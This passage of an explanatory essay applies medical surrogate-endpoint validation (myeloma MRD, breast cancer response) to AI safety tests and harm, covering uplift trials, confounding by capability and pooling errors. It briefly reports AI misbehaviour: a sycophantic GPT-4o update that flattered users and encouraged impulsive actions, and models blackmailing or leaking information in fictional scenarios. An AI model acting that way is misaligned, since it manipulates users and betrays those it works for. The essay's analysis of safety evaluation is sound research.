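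In the eye trial, the measurement behind the yes-or-no result exists, because "lost at least two lines" is a cut-off on a reading chart. If the true outcome is also yes or no, it gets its own latent variable, and the individual-level R² is the squared correlation between the two latent errors. This R² describes how closely the graded measurements would be related, so it overstates how well a doctor who sees only the yes or no can predict a patient's outcome. It also depends on the assumed distribution of the latent variables, which is hard to check with yes-or-no data.

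A second measure, the global odds ratio, is popular in cancer research, where the true outcome is usually a length of time. FDA (2024), a briefing for a meeting of advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration, gives an example. Suppose that 75% of patients who respond to treatment have no progression of their cancer for at least four years, compared with 33% of the others. The odds are 3 to 1 for responders and about 0.5 to 1 for the others, so the odds ratio is 6. A model called the Plackett copula assumes that this ratio, θ, is the same whichever time t one chooses:

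θ = [P(S=1, T>t) × P(S=0, T≤t)] / [P(S=1, T≤t) × P(S=0, T>t)].

A θ of 1 means no association. If both outcomes are yes or no, θ is an ordinary odds ratio, like the adjusted association of 18.5 in the eye trial. θ has no upper limit, so researchers can't compare it directly with an R².

The third measure comes from information theory, and it does have a scale from 0 to 1. Ensor and Weir (2019), in *Evaluation of surrogacy in the multi-trial setting based on information theory*, build on a proposal by Alonso and Molenberghs. They begin with entropy, which measures how uncertain an outcome is:

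H(T) = −Σ p ln p,

where the sum runs over the possible values of T and p is the probability of each. The mutual information, I(S,T), is the amount by which entropy falls once the surrogate is known. The measure of association is then

R²_h = 1 − e^(−2 I(S,T)).

For two normally distributed outcomes, R²_h equals the ordinary R². But it can't reach 1 when the true outcome is yes-or-no, because a surrogate can't remove more uncertainty about the outcome than there is. I(S,T) is therefore at most H(T), and R²_h is at most 1 − e^(−2H(T)). This ceiling is 0.75 if half of the patients have the outcome (H(T) is then ln 2), 0.48 if 10% do, and 0.11 if 1% do.

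We can use the eye trial as an example, ignoring treatment for simplicity. Of its 190 patients, 86 lost three lines of vision within a year, so the entropy of the true outcome is 0.689. Among patients who had lost two lines at six months, 80% went on to lose three, compared with 17% of the others. Knowing the surrogate lowers the average entropy to 0.477, so the mutual information is 0.212 and R²_h is 0.35. The maximum possible R²_h here is 0.75, so analysts divide by 0.75 to put the measure on a scale from 0 to 1, which gives 0.46.

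In practice, analysts fit two models in each trial, one that predicts the true outcome from treatment alone and one that also uses the surrogate. Twice the difference in log-likelihood (a measure of how well a model fits), divided by the number of patients, replaces 2I(S,T) in the formula. This is simpler than using a copula because it doesn't need a joint model of the surrogate and the true outcome.

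Ensor and Weir used simulations to see how much information a yes-or-no surrogate loses. They generated continuous outcomes, then divided the surrogate into two categories and the true outcome into seven, to imitate a disability scale for stroke patients. When the individual-level R² of the continuous outcomes was 0.64, the value measured after this division settled at about 0.30, and when the original R² was 0.30, the measured value was about 0.13. Even a perfect association measured only 0.48. Dividing the measured value by its maximum possible value doesn't fix this, because that maximum accounts for the entropy of the true outcome but not of the surrogate, and a surrogate with two values can't distinguish seven grades of disability.

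The trial-level R² lost much less. With 30 trials of 300 patients, the typical estimate was 0.87 when the true value was 0.90, and 0.30 when the true value was 0.30. Having few trials was a bigger problem than having yes-or-no data. With only five trials, typical estimates were 0.64 to 0.68 when the true value was 0.30. A regression with three coefficients can fit five points closely by luck, so researchers could easily mistake a poor surrogate for a fairly good one.

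Ensor and Weir also applied the method to a trial of leg compression in 2,876 stroke patients, to see whether a blood clot or death within 30 days could stand in for disability at six months. They treated each of the 94 study centres as a separate trial and found an R² of 0.17 within patients and 0.19 across centres, so the surrogate was poor at both levels.

### Minimal residual disease in myeloma

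Multiple myeloma is a cancer of plasma cells, a type of immune cell in the bone marrow. Median survival for newly diagnosed patients has risen from about 3.5 years in the late 1990s to more than ten years, so a trial that measures survival now takes a very long time. Laboratories can detect minimal residual disease (MRD), the small number of cancer cells that may remain in the bone marrow after treatment. A patient is MRD-negative if the share of marrow cells that are cancerous is below a cut-off, such as one in 100,000.

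The surrogate is therefore a cell count turned into a yes or no, and the answer depends on the cut-off. A patient with one cancer cell in 30,000 tests negative at a cut-off of one in 10,000 but positive at one in 100,000.

Two teams, one at the University of Miami and the other an international group called i2TEAMM, asked the FDA to accept MRD-negativity as an early outcome in myeloma trials. Both counted patients as MRD-negative only if standard tests also showed a complete response to treatment. Their main true outcome was progression-free survival, and they estimated the trial-level R² with both a weighted regression and a Plackett copula.

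i2TEAMM set thresholds in advance. Ge, Shohoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Individual and Trial Level Association Metrics*, describe its full criteria, which have two grades of success:

| Status | Trial-level R² | Global odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Validated surrogate | One estimate above 0.8, with a lower confidence limit above 0.6, and neither below 0.7 | Above 3, with a lower confidence limit above 1 |
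| Reasonably likely surrogate, first route | One estimate above 0.8, with a lower confidence limit above 0.5, and neither below 0.7 | Any value |
| Reasonably likely surrogate, second route | Any value | Above 3, with a lower confidence limit above 1 |

The FDA briefing notes that no FDA guidance sets such thresholds. The second route to "reasonably likely" is very permissive because it requires no evidence that treatment effects on the surrogate predict treatment effects on the true outcome.

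i2TEAMM obtained the records of 12,926 patients from 20 trials, which provided 34 comparisons between treatments. Many comparisons were unusable because too few patients had an MRD test at about nine months. The only patient group with at least ten usable comparisons, the minimum in the analysis plan, was newly diagnosed patients who were eligible for a stem-cell transplant. In this group, 11 comparisons with 3,298 patients gave an R² of 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.79) by regression and 0.44 (0.01 to 0.88) with the copula. MRD-negativity had clearly failed i2TEAMM's test for a validated surrogate.

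The team suspected that mixing cut-offs had caused the disappointing result. Five of the 11 comparisons used one cancer cell in 10,000, five used one in 100,000 and one used one in a million. The line relating the two treatment effects looked steeper at one in 100,000 than at one in 10,000. When i2TEAMM kept only the comparisons at one in 100,000 and added newly diagnosed patients who were not eligible for a transplant, the R² rose to 0.73 by regression and 0.67 with the copula. A stricter cut-off is plausibly a better guide to how well a treatment works, but i2TEAMM advised caution because it chose this analysis after seeing the first result. Both estimates were still below 0.8, and their lower confidence limits were 0.38 and 0.31.

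Another analysis could not include a trial called ICARIA because nobody in its control group was MRD-negative, which made the odds ratio infinite. This is a drawback of the method, since a drug that produces responses where the control treatment produces none may be especially interesting.

The Miami team had eight comparisons with 4,907 patients. The R² for progression-free survival was 0.67 (0.43 to 0.91) by regression and 0.84 (0.64 to more than 0.99) with the copula, so the estimate exceeded 0.8 only with the copula. For overall survival, it was only 0.21 by regression and 0.32 with the copula. The link within patients was clearer, and the team's published paper, *EVIDENCE meta-analysis*, reports a global odds ratio of 4.02 (2.57 to 5.46) for progression-free survival.

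FDA statisticians pooled the two teams' data and found a similar split. At nine months, the global odds ratios for progression-free survival were 2.85, 6.55 and 7.40 in three groups of patients, and all the confidence intervals excluded 1. But in two of those groups, trial-level R² estimates ranged from 0.01 to 0.47. One of these two groups had only four comparisons, probably too few for a reliable estimate.

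i2TEAMM's global odds ratios for the same three groups were much higher, at 9.15, 11.95 and 16.24. The FDA attributes the gap to differences in the trials included and in the treatment of missing data. i2TEAMM left out patients who had no MRD result, while the FDA counted them as MRD-positive. The rule for missing data made little difference to the trial-level estimates.

### What regulators decided

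On 12 April 2024, the FDA's advisers unanimously supported MRD as an outcome for accelerated approval. Accelerated approval allows a company to sell a drug based on a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict benefit, usually on condition that the company later confirms the benefit. Because the trial-level results were so mixed, the case for MRD seems to have rested largely on the strong patient-level association.

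The FDA's *Minimal Residual Disease and Complete Response in Multiple Myeloma* (2026), a draft guidance from January, follows the committee's advice. In it, the FDA asks companies to choose in advance a cut-off of one in 100,000 or stricter, and suggests repeating the analysis at other cut-offs, such as one in 10,000 and one in a million. Patients with missing results should stay in the denominator of the response rate. The FDA prefers randomised trials that continue after the MRD analysis, so that the same trial can later show whether patients live longer or go longer without progression.

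The guidance also limits where companies can use the surrogate. The FDA considers the data insufficient for maintenance treatment and for smouldering myeloma, an early form of the disease. None of the trials in the 2024 analyses tested CAR-T therapies, which use a patient's own modified immune cells, so the FDA doesn't know whether the results apply to them.

According to OncLive's *CHMP provides positive opinion for MRD negativity as an end point*, a European Medicines Agency committee similarly supported the surrogate for conditional approval, which also comes before final evidence of benefit.

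In later analyses, MRD-negativity looks somewhat better as a surrogate for progression-free survival. i2TEAMM's published paper, *Minimal residual disease based end point*, uses the cut-off of one in 100,000 and reports R² values of 0.61 to 0.70 for three patient groups combined. OncLive (2026) reports that in an analysis of 12 trials, MRD-negativity met criteria set in advance as a surrogate for progression-free survival, but not for overall survival. The patients' myeloma had returned or resisted treatment, but they were still at a fairly early stage of therapy. As in colorectal cancer, later treatments may hide the first drug's effect on overall survival.

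### How often the criteria give the wrong answer

Nobody knows the true R² in real trials, so nobody can tell whether i2TEAMM's criteria led to the right decision. Ge and colleagues, statisticians at the University of North Carolina and AstraZeneca, therefore applied the criteria to simulated trials in which they had set the true R² themselves.

They varied the true trial-level R² (0.3, 0.65 or 0.95), the true global odds ratio (1, 3 or 7) and the number of trials (10, 20 or 30). They also varied the number of patients in each trial, the average treatment effects and the rate of censoring, which means that follow-up ends before a patient has had the event. For each combination they generated 100 sets of trials. This table shows how often the surrogate met i2TEAMM's criteria for a validated surrogate:

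| True trial-level R² | True odds ratio of 1 | True odds ratio of 3 | True odds ratio of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 5.6% | 4.2% | 3.4% |
| 0.65 | 23.4% | 26.1% | 24.9% |
| 0.95 | 48.8% | 69.0% | 74.5% |

A surrogate with a true R² of 0.65 should not count as validated under these criteria, but it did in about a quarter of the simulations. An excellent surrogate, with an R² of 0.95 and an odds ratio of 7, failed the criteria in about a quarter. The criteria for a reasonably likely surrogate excluded almost nothing. Every surrogate with a true odds ratio of 3 or 7 met them, as did 98.8% of those with a trial-level R² of 0.30 and no association within patients.

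This happened because the estimated global odds ratios were far too high. When the true value was 1, the average estimate was about 5.6, well above the threshold of 3. True values of 3 and 7 gave average estimates of about 11 and 21. The average overestimate grew with censoring, from 163% at the lowest censoring rate to 482% at the highest.

Ge and colleagues suggest that the timing of the test is partly responsible. Their simulation tested patients for MRD at six months and recorded anyone whose follow-up or progression-free time ended earlier as MRD-positive. Patients who progressed before six months therefore could not count as responders, which makes response appear associated with longer survival even if it isn't. Real trials have the same problem if analysts count patients who progress before the test as non-responders. A landmark analysis avoids it by comparing only patients who are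 still free of progression on the day of the test.

Estimates of the trial-level R² tended towards the middle of the range. The average estimate was 0.39 when the true value was 0.30, and 0.70 when it was 0.95. Larger trials could make this worse. In one set of simulations with a true value of 0.95, the average estimate was 0.90 with 300 patients per trial but 0.76 with 1,000. More data should bring an estimate closer to the truth, so the estimation or the simulation probably has a systematic error. The exact percentages in the table may therefore not apply to real trials. But the second route to "reasonably likely" would remain weak even with a perfect estimate of the odds ratio, because it ignores the trial level.

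Ge and colleagues also analysed 11 real myeloma trials, using patient data reconstructed from published survival curves. The copula gave a trial-level R² of 0.68, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.28 to 0.89. A regression that weighted trials by size gave 0.69, but one that weighted them by the precision of their effects on MRD gave 0.998. These are all reasonable methods, and their results differ too much to rely on a single estimate. The trials also had fairly similar treatment effects, which makes it hard to fit a line.

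The global odds ratio was 4.37 (3.78 to 4.96), so MRD-negativity would count as "reasonably likely" under i2TEAMM's criteria even though its trial-level R² was too low. Ge and colleagues then simulated trials like these 11, with a true odds ratio of 4. The estimates averaged 13, which suggests that the true odds ratio in the real trials may be lower than 4.37.

### Pathological complete response in breast cancer

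In myeloma, the trial-level association is uncertain. In the 12 breast cancer trials mentioned earlier, the surrogate was pathological complete response, meaning that a pathologist finds no remaining tumour in the tissue the surgeon removes after drug treatment. The trial-level association there was close to zero, although the association among individual patients was strong.

Cortazar and colleagues' pooled analysis of these trials included 11,955 patients. Buyse, Saad and colleagues give a confidence interval of 0 to 0.25 for its trial-level R² of 0.03. Even at 0.25, a drug's effect on complete response would explain only a quarter of the variation in its effect on later events. At the patient level, the hazard ratio of 0.44 had a narrow confidence interval, from 0.39 to 0.51.

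Critics of the analysis objected that it included only 12 trials, that the trials compared very different treatments, and that they mixed several molecular types of breast cancer. These objections are reasonable, and a better surrogate might emerge within one type of cancer or one class of drug. Some critics also argued that the association within patients was enough. Buyse, Saad and colleagues reject this because confounding could produce that association regardless of a particular drug's effect.

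They also describe how doctors' decisions can weaken the trial-level association. A patient who still has a tumour after the first drugs may get more aggressive treatment after surgery. If that treatment works, patients given a drug with fewer complete responses can survive as long as those given a drug with more, because more of the first group got the extra treatment. The surrogate could then fail across trials even if eliminating the tumour does help patients.

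Disease-free survival, the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies, did much better as a surrogate in breast cancer. In eight trials of drugs for HER2-positive tumours, with 21,480 patients, effects on disease-free survival predicted effects on overall survival with an R² of 0.85 (0.67 to 1.00), after the researchers excluded one outlying trial. Because disease-free survival is graded and also much closer to the true outcome than a tissue sample is, the comparison can't show how much of the improvement comes from avoiding a yes-or-no measure. Disease-free survival also takes longer to measure than a tissue sample, though less time than overall survival. It takes about six years for a fifth of patients to relapse or die, and about 13 years for a fifth to die.

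The FDA accepts pathological complete response for accelerated approval but requires evidence of longer-term benefit for full approval. Buyse, Saad and colleagues consider this position clinically defensible. They call it "ambiguous" as a judgment about surrogacy because nobody has shown that the surrogate works at the trial level.

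## What are the trials, treatments and patients when the data are model releases?

To use the medical method on AI safety tests, analysts first have to decide what counts as a trial. The simplest choice is to count each model release as one. The treatment is then the change from the old model to the new one, the safety test is the surrogate, and real-world harm is the true outcome.

Suppose a company has a model that complies with 10% of the harmful requests in a test, and replaces it with one that complies with 6%. The odds ratio is 0.57, and its logarithm, −0.55, is the effect on the surrogate (α). Suppose also that investigators eventually trace 20 frauds per million users to the old model and 15 per million to the new one. The logarithm of 15/20, −0.29, is the effect on harm (β). This release gives one point on the graph of treatment effects, and analysts would need many releases to calculate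 a trial-level R².

It is harder to choose a control, and harder still to find anything that corresponds to a patient. Researchers have three designs to choose from:

| Design | Unit | Control | Effect on the test | Effect on harm | Association that analysts can estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model against its predecessor | A release | The previous model | Change in score | Change in the rate of harm | Trial-level, given many releases |
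| People with access against people without | A participant | People with ordinary tools, such as web search | Difference in early steps completed | Difference in final success at a stand-in task | Individual-level within a trial, and trial-level across trials |
| Comparison across released models | A model | None | None, only scores | None, only amounts of harm | Correlation between models |

### A new model against its predecessor

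A company can compare two models in an A/B test, which assigns users at random to one version or the other. OpenAI did this before it updated its GPT-4o model in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its pre-release tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Four days after the rollout began, OpenAI started to withdraw the update because the model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions.

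The experiment had a proper control group, but its outcomes were thumbs-up ratings, preferences and usage. None of these measures harm, and users may give higher ratings to a model that agrees with them too much.

More often, a company replaces the old model for everyone, so the control is the harm the old model did earlier. The difference in harm then includes the effects of everything else that changed in the meantime, such as the number of users and how carefully people report incidents.

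In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compare predicted and actual misbehaviour across successive OpenAI models. Before each release, they take real conversations with the current model, have the new model write the next reply, and count how often it misbehaves. After release, they count the same kinds of misbehaviour in real use. Across 60 combinations of release and type of misbehaviour, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

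That figure compares rates, not changes in rates. Some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others, so even a forecast of no change could have a high correlation. For the GPT-5.4 model, the simulation beat such a forecast in only 11 of 20 categories, though it did better where rates had changed a lot. The true outcome here is also misbehaviour by the model, which may not hurt anyone. Outsiders can rarely repeat the comparison because companies usually can't share private conversations, as OpenAI acknowledges.

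### People with access against people without

In an uplift trial, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without an AI model, so the treatment is access. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend reporting the result as a ratio:

U = performance with the model / performance without it.

A ratio of 1 means the model adds nothing to the tools people already have. If nobody succeeds without the model, U is infinite, like the odds ratio in the ICARIA myeloma trial. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a warning that the model gives people an ability they previously lacked.

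This control group has no model, but when a company releases a new model, the public already has the old one. Comparing two trials with the same task and similar control groups can give an estimate of how much the new model improves on the old one. Vaccaro and colleagues list Anthropic's results for a task about reconstructing a virus, where U was 1.32 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 1.82 for Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5. Dividing 1.97 by 1.82 suggests that Opus 4.5 improved performance by about 8% over Opus 4. But Vaccaro and colleagues could not give sample sizes for these results, so the 8% could easily be due to chance.

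Vaccaro and colleagues also propose a regression that predicts U from a model's benchmark scores, so that developers don't have to run a new trial for every minor version. A benchmark score is a property of the treatment, like a drug's strength in a test tube, not a measurement of each participant. The regression might still predict well, but there are very few trials to fit it to. With the three Claude models above, a regression with an intercept and two benchmarks would fit perfectly whatever the scores were.

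In some trials, the participants take the benchmark themselves. For example, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) recruited 57 novices for tasks from eight benchmarks, including a virology test. This design measures how access to a model affects test scores but does not show how it affects later outcomes.

Uplift trials measure performance on a safe task that resembles the dangerous one, rather than harm itself, because researchers can't ask people to build weapons. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest checking whether uplift on one safe task predicts uplift on similar ones, with an R² above 0.25, for example, being sufficient. In their appendix, they recommend a correlation of at least 0.25, which is an R² of only about 0.06. Both thresholds are far below the 0.8 that i2TEAMM required in myeloma, and neither shows whether uplift on a safe task predicts uplift in a real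 attack.

### A comparison without a control

The third design is the easiest. Analysts collect test scores for many released models, find some measure of harm for each, and calculate a correlation. Without a control, they can't estimate treatment effects. The correlation has the same weakness as the one between extra heartbeats and sudden death. Models differ in price, safeguards, release date and number of users, and any of these could affect both the score and the harm.

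Subtracting the previous release's score and harm from each release's own would turn these data into before-and-after comparisons. The comparisons would still lack random assignment, but they would at least concern the effect of a change.

### Why there are usually no patients

In the eye trial, each patient had both an early and a late result. A safety test produces a result for each prompt, while harm data describe incidents and victims, so no prompt or victim has both a test result and a later outcome. A fraud victim, for example, may never have used the model.

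When no unit has both results, analysts can't calculate an individual-level R², an adjusted association or a global odds ratio, and they can't check Prentice's fourth condition. For most AI tests, this rules out the kind of evidence that did most to get minimal residual disease accepted in myeloma. Schultzberg makes the same point about tests of AI products, which score a model's answers while companies care about what users do. He adds that the trial-level association doesn't need a shared unit, because both are effects of the change being tested.

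Uplift trials are an exception. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory trial with 153 novices that recorded both the steps and the final result for each participant. Analysts can therefore test whether participants who got further in the early steps were more likely to finish. Part of this relationship holds by definition, since nobody can finish a procedure without completing its earlier steps.

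A/B tests can also provide a shared unit if an AI judge scores the same live sessions in which the company measures outcomes. But Schultzberg notes that the errors in the two measurements may then be correlated, which can make the link between scores and outcomes look stronger than it is.

A more unusual exception is a language model that simulates the people in an experiment. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, treat the simulated response of a particular person as a surrogate for that person's real response. They need two assumptions to estimate the real treatment effect:

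1. For anyone who knows the person's characteristics and simulated response, knowing the treatment adds nothing about the real response. This is Prentice's fourth condition again.
2. The relationship between simulated and real responses is the same in the new simulation as in the human data that researchers used to calibrate it.

In tests of news headlines, the raw simulated responses recovered only 39% of the human effect, and calibration closed the gap. Persson and colleagues conclude that researchers generally can't verify the assumptions for a new intervention without human outcomes. Verifying them for harm would require data on real people who did or suffered harm, the data a surrogate is supposed to make unnecessary.

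### Four levels of validity

People who call an AI test "valid" can mean quite different things. Schultzberg distinguishes four levels of validity for companies that use A/B tests to measure the effects of product changes. The last column of this table adapts these levels to harm.

| Level | Unit | Typical evidence for a product | Counterpart for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output-level | A model's answer | An AI judge agrees with human labels | Experts agree that an answer would help an attacker |
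| Cross-system | A model | A benchmark ranks models as users do | Models with worse scores do more harm |
| Unit-level | A user within a trial | The test and the outcome go together for the same user | Participants who complete more steps are more likely to succeed |
| Trial-level | A change to the product | Changes in score predict changes in the outcome | Changes in score predict changes in harm |

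Developers usually have evidence for the first two levels, but the decision to ship a change depends on the fourth. The same reasoning applies to harm. A test can identify dangerous answers perfectly and still be useless for predicting harm, for example if attackers can get the same answers elsewhere.

The A/B test itself carries over much less well. In Schultzberg's running example, a customer-support agent succeeds if it solves a user's problem and the user doesn't come back within seven days. Serious harm is much rarer and can take far longer to appear. His illustrations also assume a log of 200 past changes. A company might collect that many small product changes, but not that many major model releases.

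Another difficulty is that the victims are often not users. A company could randomly assign its users to the old or new model and count the victims of each group, provided it could trace each crime to an account. Even then, a fraudster with the safer model might switch to another company's model. The experiment would then show less harm from the group with the safer model, while the total number of frauds stayed the same.

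Schultzberg's method also has the company run an A/B test if the test result is unclear. This fallback suits small product changes, but it would be risky when the possible outcome is a biological attack, because it would give the model to a random sample of the public.

### Are releases draws from one population?

The method assumes that trials are independent draws from one population, which is known as exchangeability. This has to hold for releases too, including the next one. Schultzberg calls it the strongest assumption in his paper, even for changes to a single company's product. It is less likely to hold for model releases because a few developers make most of the leading models and reuse data, training methods and sometimes the whole underlying model. For example, Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 share an underlying model, so they are not two independent observations.

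Biologists face this problem when they compare species, because species share ancestors. *Stochastic models in phylogenetic comparative methods* (2024) warns that ignoring this shared ancestry gives wrong confidence intervals and p-values. Linguists who compare languages often let each language family have its own average, but *Computational Typology* (2025) explains that this captures only part of the dependence, because some languages within a family are more closely related than others. The same is probably true of model families, so a separate average for each developer would help but might not be enough. Biologists and linguists can do better by using family trees, but outsiders would struggle to draw one for AI models because companies don't always disclose how they made them.

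Time causes a further problem. Newer models are more capable, more people use them, and reports of harm may grow for that reason alone. In this invented series, a higher score means more dangerous skills:

| Invented release | Score | Harm reports per month | Change in score | Change in reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 | – | – |
| 2 | 14 | 120 | 4 | 20 |
| 3 | 20 | 140 | 6 | 20 |
| 4 | 24 | 170 | 4 | 30 |
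| 5 | 30 | 200 | 6 | 30 |

Across the five releases, the R² between score and harm reports is 0.99, so an analyst who compared models without a control would conclude that the test was almost perfect. Comparing each model with its predecessor shows no link. The R² across those four changes is zero, because a rise of 6 points was followed, on average, by the same increase in reports as a rise of 4.

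Taking differences removes a steady trend, but not one that speeds up and slows down. If developers make their biggest advances in the same months that AI use grows fastest, changes in score and changes in harm will still be correlated. Dividing harm by the number of users would help, and a simultaneous randomised comparison would help more.

### Do safety scores just measure capability?

General capability is probably the most important common cause of test scores and harm. A more capable model tends to do better on tests of dangerous skills, and it may also attract more users, including criminals. Its test score could then predict harm even if the tested skills did not contribute to that harm.

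Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models from nine developers on four safety benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. They also measured the models' general knowledge with two sets of exam questions, MMLU and GPQA. They compared how the tests ranked the models, using a correlation that runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones.

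How strongly a safety score correlated with knowledge depended partly on the scoring formula. The R-Judge benchmark asks a model to identify unsafe behaviour in records of what agents did. Its correlation with MMLU, a knowledge test, was 0.71 when the score was average accuracy on safe and unsafe records, but only 0.16 when the score was the share of safe records that the model correctly recognised.

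Another benchmark, AgentHarm, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails counts as safe. Of the 18 models that completed three of the benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm safety score and the second-lowest GPQA score. Low capability can't fully explain its safety score, because Mixtral-8x22B scored only slightly higher on GPQA and tied for the worst safety score.

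Wang and colleagues also compared the scores with behaviour outside the four benchmarks. Models with more knowledge did better at customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but were also more likely to blackmail someone or leak information in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and safe behaviour). The second correlation was weaker, at −0.16, in a larger set of 40 models, though the difference could be due to chance.

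After adjusting for knowledge, the study found one strong association, a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and a test of whether users could trick models into answering forbidden requests. The 95% interval, calculated by resampling developers, was 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so this is closer to two cholesterol tests agreeing than to cholesterol predicting heart attacks. The three safety benchmarks with enough data did not detectably improve on knowledge alone in predicting success at ordinary tasks or behaviour in the blackmail scenarios. But with about 20 models, the study would have missed moderate associations.

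The results also show that correlations based on a small set of models can be unreliable. R-Judge and AgentHarm seemed to trade off across seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation across 18 models was 0.02. A quarter of random sets of seven drawn from those 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Even the 18-model correlation varied between −0.22 and 0.39 when Wang and colleagues left out one developer's models at a time.

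So some safety scores do more than track capability, but this audit had no control and did not measure real-world harm. Adjusting for capability is also not always right. In a test of whether a model can help make a weapon, capability is part of the danger, so adjusting for it could remove a real warning. The adjusted result is useful for the narrower question of whether the safety test predicts anything that a cheap knowledge exam does not.

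### How pooling can create an association

Combining every kind of change, from new filters to new generations of models, can make a test look predictive even when it predicts nothing within each kind. Analysts with few releases will be tempted to do this. Schultzberg illustrates the problem with two equally common classes of intervention. Within each class, the effects on the test and on the outcome both have a variance of 1 and are unrelated, so the R² is zero. But both effects average −3 in the first class and 3 in the second, so they are strongly correlated when the classes are combined.

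The overall average is zero, so each class average lies 3 units from it, which adds 3² = 9 to both variances and to the covariance. In the combined data:

variance of each effect = 1 + 9 = 10

covariance of the two effects = 0 + 9 = 9

R² = 9² / (10 × 10) = 0.81.

The first class might be filters, which lower both dangerous-skill scores and harm, and the second might be new generations, which raise both. The R² of 0.81 would then reflect only the difference between the two classes, and the scores would not help a developer choose between two filters.

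Schultzberg also simulated two classes of changes, one with an R² of 0.72, meant to resemble small changes to a model's instructions, and one with an R² of 0.02, meant to resemble replacements of the whole model. Pooling them gave an R² of 0.27, which describes neither class. When he applied a decision rule based on the pooled data to the weaker class, 10.6% of the shipped changes did not help, although the rule was meant to keep that share below 5%. He considers the usual validation of benchmarks across different models an extreme case of this pooling mistake, because the models differ far more than two versions of a product do.

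He recommends fixing the classes before looking at the results. Analysts can then test whether the line has the same slope in each class, and whether it predicts the outcomes of changes they left out of the fit. These tests need several changes in each class, and narrower classes contain fewer.

### Letting the relationship differ between classes

Medical statisticians have a compromise between combining everything and analysing each class alone. Papanikos, Thompson and colleagues (2019), in *A Bayesian hierarchical meta-analytic method for modelling surrogate relationships*, give each treatment class j its own line:

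β_ij = λ_0j + λ_1j α_ij + scatter.

In the simpler version of their model, the slopes λ_1j are draws from a common normal distribution, so the estimate for a class with few trials also uses information from the other classes. The second version also allows a class's slope to be unrelated to the others, and the data determine how much each estimate depends on the other classes.

They applied both versions to 35 trials in advanced colorectal cancer, with progression-free survival as the surrogate for overall survival. When they analysed each class separately, the slope was 0.32 for chemotherapy and 0.48 for drugs that block the growth of blood vessels, and both intervals excluded zero. For anti-EGFR drugs, which block a growth signal in cancer cells, the slope was 0.13, with an interval from −0.54 to 1.03. Borrowing information from the other classes narrowed the interval to between −0.16 and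 0.64, which still included zero, so the surrogate remained unproven for that class.

Borrowing can help a lot when data are scarce. In one set of simulations, a class had only four trials but a strong association. Separate analysis detected the association 6% of the time, while the simpler borrowing model detected it 82% of the time. But when the classes were small and one was different, the simpler model estimated the slopes less accurately than separate analyses, with an average error of 0.17 compared with 0.15. The more flexible version reduced the error to 0.14.

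A surrogate's performance can also vary between groups of patients. According to *SurroPilot* (2026), a surrogate in cancer can work much better in some molecular subgroups than in others. For AI, a test might similarly predict harm by novices but not by experts, who need different kinds of help. Separating these groups would divide the small number of releases further, and analysts would have to borrow more information between groups with less evidence that the groups are alike.

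## Does reducing a test to pass or fail discard what validation needs?

With so few releases, analysts need to learn as much as they can from each one. Pass/fail reporting can limit what they learn, and how much depends on whether it applies to individual tasks or to the whole release. If each task is scored pass or fail, the release still has a graded pass rate, so testers lose only some precision and can usually regain it by adding tasks. If a company reports only an overall verdict, each release has one of two values, and adding tasks can't recover the differences between releases with the same verdict.

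### Pass/fail items still give a graded result

The standard error of a pass rate p on n independent tasks is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a model that passes half the tasks, that is 3.5 percentage points with 200 tasks and 1.1 points with 2,000. Validation compares two releases, and the difference between their pass rates has a standard error about 1.4 times as large, or 5.0 and 1.6 points. So a test with 200 tasks could easily miss a change of 5 points, while one with 2,000 would probably detect it. Yu and colleagues found that safety benchmarks typically give no confidence intervals, so readers often can't tell whether a test is precise enough to detect such a change.

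The simulations by Ensor and Weir suggest that this kind of reduction does little damage at the trial level.

Extra tasks add much less precision to a comparison between models when nearly every attempt fails or nearly every attempt succeeds, as with rare outcomes in medical trials. Testers would need about 18,000 tasks per model to measure the log odds ratio at pass rates of 0.1% and 0.2% as precisely as they could with 100 per model at pass rates of 40% and 50%. Using easier tasks, or giving partial credit for completed steps, would require less testing.

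Tasks with many steps often have pass rates close to zero. If a model completes each step with probability p, and a pass requires L independent steps, the pass rate is p^L. For a ten-step task, raising p from 50% to 70% raises the pass rate only from 0.1% to 2.8%, but raising p to 90% brings the pass rate to 35%. A developer who watched only the pass rate would see little change and then a large jump.

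### Sudden jumps in capability

Researchers have argued about such jumps for several years. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Nobody could predict such an ability by extrapolating from smaller models, which is worrying if the ability is dangerous.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) proposed that the scoring often causes the jump. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules. One gives a point only if the model's most probable option is correct, and the other only if the answer matches the target exactly.

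They also rescored arithmetic answers from the GPT-3 family of models. Under exact matching, accuracy seemed to jump as the models grew, but performance improved smoothly when they counted how much of each answer was wrong. With a larger test set, even exact matching showed that the smaller models were better than chance. A test of 100 questions can't distinguish an accuracy of 0.1% from zero, so some abilities seemed missing only because correct answers were too rare to detect.

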